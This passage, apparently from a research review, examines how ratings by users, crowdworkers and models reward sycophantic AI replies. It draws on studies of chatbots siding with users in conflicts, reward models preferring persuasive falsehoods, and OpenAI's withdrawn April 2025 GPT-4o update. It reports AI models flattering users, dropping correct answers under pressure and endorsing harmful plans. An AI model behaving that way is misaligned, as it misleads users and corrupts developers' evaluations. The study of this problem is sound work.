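Replacing the human evaluators with language models would lose some of this protection. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people were evenly split. In the earlier imitation study, GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', so they would not have revealed the imitation models' weaknesses either.

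Developers can correct a reward model once they know which features it overvalues. The researchers added training pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature, and trained the reward models on the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together. The models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. The same treatment for lists slightly increased disagreement with people, from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did.

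## Users rating an assistant that agrees with them

In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, evaluators read replies to someone else's opinions and showed no clear preference for agreement. People who rate their own conversations have a stake in the answer, which can produce a shared error that is easy to overlook.

Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, quarrel over a broken lamp, and each describes the quarrel to the same chatbot. It tells each of them that the other should pay, and both press the thumbs-up button. Both overrate the chatbot because it agreed with them, although Ben would have rejected Ana's reply if he had seen it. A developer who trained on Ana's ratings and kept Ben's for evaluation would see both sets of ratings rise. The earlier method for estimating shared error, in which both people judge the same labelled outputs, would not reveal the problem, because Ben would be reading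 replies written for Ana.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. With no special instructions, the model judged the narrator not at fault in both versions of 24.6% of the conflicts. This rose to 62.7% when they instructed it to put agreement first. Not every such pair is a contradiction, because in some conflicts nobody is at fault, but the instruction alone caused the increase.

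### Eleven models and Reddit's verdicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, with human judgments. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They chose posts on which readers had blamed the poster. They also used 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts. A language model classified each reply. Among replies that took an explicit position, the endorsement rate is the share that affirmed the user's action.

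On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. On general advice, human advisers endorsed the user 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher, which probably means 48 percentage points, since they label it as a difference from the human rate.

The rate excludes replies that took no position, which were the majority. The typical model took an explicit position on only 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful acts. A rate of 47% therefore means the model explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the harmful acts.

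The Reddit comparison also exaggerates the gap between models and people. The human endorsement rate was zero because the researchers selected only posts where the verdict went against the poster. Individual outsiders are more divided. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had 200 Prolific participants judge similar posts. Even when Reddit's top comment and a language model had both blamed the poster, participants disagreed 27% of the time.

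In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline used to measure sycophancy, because highly rated comments and expert replies may not resemble what people say to someone they know. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the letter's statement that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." In reply to Meng, Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right comparison depends on the role a user expects the AI to play. They had chosen third parties with no stake because people often treat AI as a neutral source, and crowdworkers' judgments gave similar results. They said it was an open question whether friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers do.

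Isley and colleagues compared each model with itself. They gave it the same conflict twice, in the poster's own words and in a neutral third-person account, and checked which version drew the more lenient verdict. A score of 0.5 means the point of view made no difference, and a higher score means the model favoured the person it was talking to. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. Cheng and colleagues tested older models, which may have deferred more. Some of those models' disagreement with Reddit may also have been a real difference in judgment.

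### People in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the poster had done. Reddit's readers had blamed the poster in all four conflicts, but participants did not know this. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an agreeing or a critical model for eight turns.

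The table gives the estimated effect of agreement compared with criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
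| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Agreeing replies made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, and people rated these replies higher on every measure. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing ones. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

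Participants rated a reply about 0.6 points lower for quality and 1.1 points lower for integrity when they believed an AI rather than a person had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

Reddit's verdict serves as a rough reference label for the imagined conflicts, but the live chats have no such label. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same name that covers two of the experiments, say they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them the agreeing model gave the better answer.

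Participants also often described the agreeing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Enjoying support is a preference, but this description is a belief about the model, and it can be false. Ana would presumably drop that belief if she saw what the chatbot had told Ben. In the second experiment, agreement most influenced the people who thought the adviser more objective.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from people rewarding agreement and how much from people penalizing criticism. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared an agreeing AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who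 had talked to the agreeing AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that much of the harm in the *Science* experiments arose because the agreeing model didn't offer the correction that the critical model did.

### Four versions of one assistant

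A developer choosing between versions of a model would want to know whether users can tell a reliable one from an agreeable one. Naveed and Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different standing instructions. They instructed the accurate version, which they call "objective", to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful. They instructed a second version to agree mildly and a third to agree strongly, and gave the default version no such instruction.

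On ordinary knowledge questions, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%. They differed on a modified form of the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The researchers recorded how often the model's final answer was still correct. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, then rated that version on five-point scales.

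| Version | Correct under pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the accurate version | Respect, compared with the accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

Users also trusted the accurate version 0.52 points less than the default. The other three versions did not differ significantly in respect, satisfaction or trust. A developer relying on these ratings would have rejected the most accurate version and had no reason to prefer the default to one that ended up wrong more than nine times in ten under pressure.

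However, the participants never saw those wrong answers. The policy questions had no answer key, and Naveed and Fain say that nobody knowingly preferred a falsehood. People might have rated the agreeable versions lower if they had seen them abandon a correct answer. Each version had only about 50 participants, and the default already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, so the experiment could have missed a modest further gain from flattery. The evidence that people approved less of versions less agreeable than the default is stronger than the evidence that making the assistant more agreeable brought no gain.

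Participants ended 13.9% of their discussions with the accurate version less sure of their opinion than when they began, compared with 3.6% for the default, although the difference was borderline significant after correction for the number of outcomes. Losing confidence may be unpleasant, but it is not necessarily a bad result, since on contested questions it might mean the conversation had raised something new.

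### The wording of the question

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 participants to each describe a personal situation and have three short conversations about it, with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging version of GPT-4o. The versions were labelled only A, B and C, in random order. When asked which version they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the agreeing one, well above the third expected by chance.

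People who chose the agreeing version mostly gave reasons about the experience of talking to it. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

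In another of their experiments, 391 people rated either the agreeing or the neutral version after one conversation. The agreeing version scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for recognising people's strengths and 0.54 higher for understanding and care. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, which could have been chance. An evaluation would therefore have clearly favoured the agreeing version if it measured whether users felt understood, but not if it measured only practical advice.

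Asking users how helpful an assistant was does not separate useful answers from agreeable ones, because people may call both helpful. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some of whom had no AI, participants consistently rated conversations with the agreeing version as more helpful than conversations with the other two versions. The group with the agreeing version also reported slightly less satisfaction with their dealings with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). Ratings given at the end of a conversation could not have measured this difference.

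### Tone or agreement

People may dislike the way an assistant disagrees with them rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain concede that their instructions changed both, so their results can't separate the two.

Isley and colleagues took 100 replies telling Reddit posters they were in the wrong, half written by people and half by language models, and had a model rewrite each one to be more receptive without changing the verdict. A receptive reply acknowledges the other person's view, hedges its claims and looks for common ground, but it doesn't have to concede anything. Then 200 participants compared originals and rewrites side by side. They were judging replies to other people's posts, so flattery can't explain their choices.

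Participants rated the receptive versions of the human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, and those who agreed that the poster was in the wrong rated them 1.66 points higher. People therefore reward tone when the substance is the same. They have a good reason to, since they also expected the poster to be more likely to listen to the gentler version.

For replies that a language model had written, the gain was only 0.13 points. These replies were already much gentler than Reddit comments, and the more receptive the original was, the less people preferred the rewrite. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, which compared two versions of a model, agreement raised quality ratings by 0.46 points. The two figures come from different kinds of judge and different study designs, but they suggest that courtesy explains only part of agreement's advantage once a model is already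 polite.

Cheng and colleagues also varied tone. A warm style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but it may have affected trust. Agreement raised perceived integrity by 0.57 points less in the warm condition, which would nearly cancel the 0.61 in the table, though the estimate is uncertain. Warmth here meant emotion, informality and personal connection, so a warm reply could still have dismissed the user's point of view. A proper test of the objection would need to compare receptive and blunt criticism among people with a real conflict.

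The overlap also affects automatic measures of sycophancy. Naveed and Fain used ELEPHANT, a benchmark that counts validation and indirectness as signs of sycophancy. When Isley and colleagues made human comments more receptive, 97.9% of the comments kept the same verdict, but their scores on such measures rose sharply. A high ELEPHANT score may therefore reflect tact. The figures for accuracy under pressure don't have this problem, since they depend only on whether the final answer was right.

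Even if raters cared only about tone, training on their ratings could still produce deference. When Isley and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score on the point-of-view test rose from 0.47 to 0.56, meaning its verdicts shifted towards the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash changed in the same direction. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, describes a similar side effect of training. It compares answers to the same questions with and without a user's mistaken belief, to separate deference from ordinary error.

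The side effect is avoidable. When Isley and colleagues had the models reach a verdict before rewriting the reply, receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, while the models' verdicts hardly changed. A developer can give users the tone they like without giving up the substance, but has to check tone and substance separately.

### When ratings and outcomes agree

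Agreeable advice does not always earn better ratings or lead to worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as dividing money, choosing investments and updating a probability. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat before making their decision.

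The ordinary model was biased towards the participant. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Even so, the gap between participants leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat, and accuracy improved by 0.12 on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would grow, as it should if such advice entrenches people. The useful information the model gave probably outweighed its flattery.

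The more sycophantic model lost most of this benefit. Users also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary model, and were somewhat less willing to use it again, so their ratings would have steered a developer away from it.

This fits the results of Naveed and Fain if approval levels off or falls once a model agrees more than current models do by default. It also fits the choice experiment, in which the alternatives agreed less than an ordinary model would. If so, user ratings may guard fairly well against extreme flattery but be a poor guide to whether a model should agree less than it does now. The tasks may also matter, since a person dividing money between two investments has less pride at stake than one who has quarrelled with a sister.

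Sometimes neither the ratings nor the outcome is informative. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with one of the four versions. Those using the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with nine for the default, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by a language model. The emails were simple complaints, which most people can write without help. On harder tasks, agreement may do more harm. Naveed and Fain cite *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo and colleagues, 2026), in which sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

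### Judges with a stake and judges without

An outsider who reads Ana's conversation gains nothing from hearing that Ana was right, and so lacks the motive that makes Ana a poor judge of the reply. In the experiment by Isley and colleagues, participants thought the poster was in the wrong 61.9% of the time. If such people reject any reply that sides with a poster they blame, about six in ten would object to a reply that endorsed these posters. A vote among several outsiders would usually catch such a reply, even though the posters themselves might well approve of it.

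Outsiders are imperfect judges too, because they usually read only the user's account, which may leave out whatever the other person would have mentioned first. They can't tell whether the user found the advice possible to follow, and they are poorly placed to judge whether a reply was comforting. Paid annotators can also favour agreement in preference datasets, so the lack of a personal stake does not remove the bias entirely.

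It is hard to estimate from these experiments how much a personal stake in a conflict affects ratings. Agreement raised ratings less among people discussing their own conflicts than among people imagining someone else's, the opposite of what simple self-interest would lead us to expect. But the imagined conflicts were ones in which Reddit users had judged against the poster, and the people imagining them each read a single reply instead of holding a conversation. In a direct comparison, outsiders would rate recorded chats on the same scales as the participants, and half of the outsiders would first read the other person's side of the story.

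## Preference for agreement in three groups of raters

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement among the paid crowdworkers whose comparisons make up Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature scored +1, −1 or 0 for a tie. A logistic regression then estimated how much weight the crowdworkers' choices gave to each one:

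P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where each φ is a feature score and each α is its weight. On pairs kept out of the fitting, this formula predicted 71.3% of choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters that had learned from the same data.

Each feature had a small effect. With everything else equal, the strongest raised a reply's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. A bias of this size can still matter, because optimisation can amplify it.

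The regression counts both warranted and unwarranted agreement with the user. GPT-4 judged which reply better fitted the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, whether stated or implied. If a vegetarian asks for a dinner recipe, the reply without meat fits better, and a good rater should choose it. The regression adjusts for which reply GPT-4 judged more truthful, but it doesn't separate users who were right from users who were mistaken.

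### Persuasive answers to false beliefs

For a more precise test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, each presented by a user who stated the false belief and asked for a comment. The researchers sorted the beliefs into eight difficulty levels by asking Claude 2, an Anthropic model, how likely each was to be true. The easiest level includes the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the belief that the sun is yellow when seen from space.

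The study used three kinds of reply. A bare correction disagreed without explanation, as in "I don't think that's right." A helpful correction explained why the user was wrong. The sycophantic reply argued for the false belief. To make it as persuasive as they could, the researchers instructed a model to deceive subtly, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections, so the test compares an unusually polished falsehood with an ordinary explanation.

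Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on HH-RLHF, scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the helpful correction above the sycophantic reply, but at the hardest level it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic reply with the helpful correction, for 1,330 judgments in all. They were not the users who held the beliefs, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. They also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. The reward model and the new crowdworkers therefore had trouble with the same kinds of question, as they would if training raters and held-out evaluators shared an error.

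The trend across levels is more reliable than the rate at any single level, since each level had only about 33 misconceptions. Faulty reference labels would also be most common at the hardest level, because it contains the statements that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the statements they labeled as misconceptions may be true. The hardest level includes the claim that processed and junk food have made human diets worse than they used to be, which many nutritionists might defend.

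In a further test, the researchers drew 4,096 replies to each misconception from the model instructed to deceive, and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which picked a truthful reply whenever there was one, still picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time because the sample contained no truthful reply. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

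### One measure for three datasets

The 2023 study used preference data from one pool of raters and one set of new crowdworkers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) applied a single measure to three public datasets whose raters had different roles. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, visitors voted on replies to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies as part of a project on the diversity of people's values.

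A language model graded each reply on a scale from 0 to 6, according to how it treated the user's claim:

| Score | Treatment of the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge |
| 1 | Soft challenge |
| 2 | Clarifying questions |
| 3 | Neutral |
| 4 | Omission of a relevant concern |
| 5 | Implicit validation |
| 6 | Explicit validation |

The agreeability gap compares the reply that a rater preferred with one that the rater passed over:

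gap = P(preferred reply scores higher) − P(preferred reply scores lower)

A positive gap means raters tended to choose the more agreeable reply. The researchers split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into pairs. The last column below leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable reply won, when scores differed |
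|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

HH-RLHF has a larger gap than the Arena only because its pairs had fewer ties. When two replies differed in agreeability, crowdworkers and Arena visitors chose the more agreeable one equally often. Ties also explain some of the small gap for Community Alignment, but not most of it. If its pairs had been tied as rarely as those in HH-RLHF, and its raters had still chosen the more agreeable reply in 52% of the untied pairs, the gap would have been about 3%.

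### Whether the user was right

A preference for agreement is a fault only when the user's claim doesn't merit agreement. Ideally, the gap would be strongly positive for valid claims and strongly negative for invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had the grader label every claim, with separate labels for claims that evidence refutes, claims that experts dispute, and claims about personal experience that nobody else can check.

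| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In one of the researchers' examples of a moral case that calls for a challenge, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. A sycophantic reply goes along with the plan, while a better one expresses sympathy, points out that these would be fake reviews and suggests posting a single honest one.

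When the user's moral claim was invalid, Arena visitors favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The Arena visitors' stake in their own conversations may explain part of this difference. But it can't fully explain agreement bias, because the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF had no such stake and showed as strong a preference for agreement overall.

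Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. This fits Community Alignment well but the Arena less well, since the Arena's largest gap above is for invalid moral claims. HH-RLHF falls in between, with a gap for contested moral claims as large as the one for valid facts.

The researchers also recorded whether each reply agreed when it should have objected or objected when it should have agreed. Preferred replies agreed inappropriately slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in the Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These differences look negligible because in most pairs both replies made this mistake or neither did. The next table, calculated from the same data, includes only the pairs in which only one reply made it.

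| Raters chose the reply that | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed inappropriately | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Objected inappropriately | 41% | 26% | 39% |

The gap near zero for Community Alignment annotators means that they didn't penalise undeserved agreement, since they chose replies with it about as often as replies without it. All three groups were harder on undeserved objections. This suggests that a model would please any of them more by erring on the side of agreement, although the replies in these pairs also differed in length, detail and much else that raters care about.

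### Limits of the comparison

The datasets differ in more than their raters. The two replies in an Arena vote usually come from different models. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appear in 37% of Community Alignment's conversations, compared with 10% in the Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. Community Alignment's annotators also had different instructions, which may have encouraged them to think about values instead of picking the reply they liked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that the measured preference depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what they are told to judge. But they ruled out language as the main reason for Community Alignment's low figure, because the gap was only +0.7% among its English conversations.

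The difference between datasets also depends on the type of case. When users with an invalid claim invited criticism, Arena visitors favoured the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the more agreeable one by 4.1. Community Alignment's American annotators favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.1% for invalid factual claims and by 3.4% for valid ones, the reverse of what a developer would want. The 10.1% figure comes from 375 pairs drawn from a smaller number of conversations, so its margin of error is at least seven points. It is still a reason not to assume that these annotators generally resist flattery.

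Small samples also affect the main contrast. The researchers report every combination of validity and subject with more than 100 pairs. If each group had just over 100 pairs for invalid moral claims, the difference of about 26 points between them would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The difference is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller. It stands out partly because it is among the most extreme of several dozen results. The −2.3% for Community Alignment may not differ from zero.

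The results also depend on an automated grader. On 299 test replies, its labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The judges were three of the researchers, who had discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. Some of the replies that raters chose and the grader counted as mistakes may therefore have been acceptable.

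Any two of the three graders that the researchers tried gave the same verdict on which reply in a pair was more agreeable, if either, only 54–61% of the time. Their averages were more consistent. Community Alignment had the smallest gap with every grader, from +1.5% to +3.4%, though the order of the other two changed. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, the Arena's gap was +10.2% and HH-RLHF's was +7.1%. Random grading errors would tend to shrink all the gaps, so the true preferences may be somewhat stronger than reported.

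Bhattacharjee and colleagues did the work at Meta, which trains language models and has an interest in whether people blame human feedback for sycophancy. Three of them, including Sheynin, also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result. These connections are not evidence of error, and other researchers can check the result because the study's code is public. But someone with no connection to any of the three datasets should regrade them.

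### Agreement and tact in requests for advice

Several of the researchers behind the *Science* study of conflicts had earlier looked for the same preference in other datasets. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets, two-thirds of them from PRISM. Preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in framing, meaning whether the reply accepted the user's premise.

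The later version of the paper, for ICLR 2026, covers four datasets. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, social sycophancy was significantly more common in the preferred replies, but the differences were small. The slight preference for agreeable replies therefore extends beyond HH-RLHF and the Arena.

It is less clear how far this preference for agreement is an error. Tact alone can raise the two measures that differed in the 2025 analysis. The analysis found no difference in framing, which is closer to the substance of the reply, but with 1,404 pairs it could easily have missed a difference of three points. Unlike the validity labels, these measures don't record whether the user's premise was sound.

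### How much preference training adds

A preference for agreement in the data does not always make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another Anthropic model. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen replies became less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested, or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes about poems and to praise arguments the user liked.

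Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed this up in three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each copy, which gives nine comparisons between the model that had only imitated example answers and the same model after preference training. Sycophancy rose in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, fell in four, and stayed level in one. Across all nine, it rose by about 0.3 points on average.

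Tülu 3, one of the three models, had the largest rise, siding with a user's stated opinions 92.0% of the time, up from 84.8%. It also had the largest fall, abandoning a correct answer when a user objected 45.1% of the time, down from 50.9%. One preference dataset can evidently increase one kind of agreement while reducing another.

These results fit a weak preference for agreement in the data better than a strong one, but they don't rule out human raters as a source of sycophancy. Developers of open models often have other language models choose the preferred answers, so the preference stage may reflect few human choices. The example answers in the earlier stage may also come from models that had already learned from human ratings, as they did for the imitators of ChatGPT. And raters who neither reward nor penalise undeserved agreement won't remove sycophancy the model already has. Sharma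 and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic.

### Training on one pool and evaluating with another

A developer who trained a model on HH-RLHF and then tested it on the Arena would have it judged by different people, who have a different role and ask their own questions. But when two replies differ in how agreeable they are, both groups choose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, and both choose undeserved agreement more often than not. If training made the model more agreeable, Arena raters would probably favor it for that, so a higher Arena rating would not be evidence against sycophancy as the cause.

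Evaluating with Community Alignment's annotators would be more informative, but perhaps not by much. Suppose that a model trained on Arena votes now agrees with users in one in five of the invalid moral cases where it used to object, and that nothing else about it changes. Suppose also that half of the pairs behind the reported gaps were ties. Arena visitors would then choose the agreeing reply in about 73% of the changed cases, and Community Alignment annotators in about 48%. With an even split on the unchanged cases, the results for these moral questions would be:

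| Evaluators | New model's win rate against the old one |
|---|---|
| Arena visitors | 54.7% |
| Community Alignment annotators | 49.5% |

The Arena would show a clear improvement. The other group would show almost no change, and the developer would need roughly 40,000 comparisons to tell 49.5% from an even split. She would need only about 1,800 if she compared just the replies in which the model had switched from objecting to agreeing, but she would have to know to look at those replies. A disagreement between the two groups should at least prompt her to investigate, since a gain that appears with only one group may come from something only that group likes.

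Training on Community Alignment and evaluating with Arena visitors could mislead a developer in another way. If the training made a model more willing to object to invalid moral claims, Arena visitors would probably rate it lower. A developer who considered their ratings more objective because the visitors had played no part in training would discard the better model.

This calculation assumes that agreement itself caused the gaps, but the agreeable replies may have won because they were also longer or warmer. The gaps are also averages, so they don't show how often an Arena visitor would approve the particular reply that fooled a crowdworker.

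### How to isolate the effect of the rater pool

To find out how much depends on the raters, researchers would have to show the same replies to all three groups. They could write pairs of replies to users' claims, one agreeing and one objecting, and match them for length and courtesy. Half the claims would be right and half wrong, as judged by experts working without a time limit. Researchers would then recruit raters using each dataset's recruitment method and randomly assign each rater to choose either the reply they would prefer or the one that serves the user best.

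If the groups still differed under the same instructions, the difference would come from the people or how they were recruited. If the difference disappeared, a developer could get most of the benefit of a new pool by rewriting the instructions for the old one. The experiment would not measure the effect of having a stake in the answer, because Arena visitors would have to judge other people's conversations.

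The experiment would be large but affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the gap between two groups, researchers would need about 1,600 judgments from each group for each combination of claim type and instructions, or 19,200 in all. Raters from all three groups should judge every pair. The researchers could then count how many of the wrong replies approved by crowdworkers like those used for HH-RLHF were also approved by the other groups.

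## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Within days the company withdrew it, because the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

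### What changed in training

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

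The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't describe the signal's form, but presumably a reward model predicted which replies would earn a thumbs-up. The update also changed how the model used memory (details that ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations) and added fresher data.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is 0.25 higher for a reply that corrects the user than for one that agrees, and each of three changes reduces that gap by 0.1. Any one change leaves the correcting reply 0.15 ahead, so a separate test of that change would find little wrong.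 All three together put the agreeing reply 0.05 ahead. Under the condition Shapira and colleagues derived for light optimisation, training would then make agreement more common instead of less.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

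### What each check found

OpenAI's second post describes the checks an update goes through before release. The table lists what each check examined and what OpenAI has disclosed about the result.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
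| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No result published |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Impressions from long sessions with the model | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly" off |

The trial was an A/B test, in which a developer gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who have the old one. If the developer assigns the versions at random, any difference beyond chance comes from the update. Users also ask their own questions, which makes a trial more realistic than a fixed set of prompts.

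But this trial relied on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI doesn't say whether it excluded people whose ratings had gone into the reward signal, though with some 500 million weekly users the overlap was probably small. Even if every participant was new, they were still users pressing the same buttons, with the same interest in hearing that they were right. If users like undeserved praise, a model that gave more of it would get a better result in the trial.

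The other two measures in the trial were less direct but not independent of the ratings. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to a model that had agreed with them, so agreement can raise usage as well as ratings.

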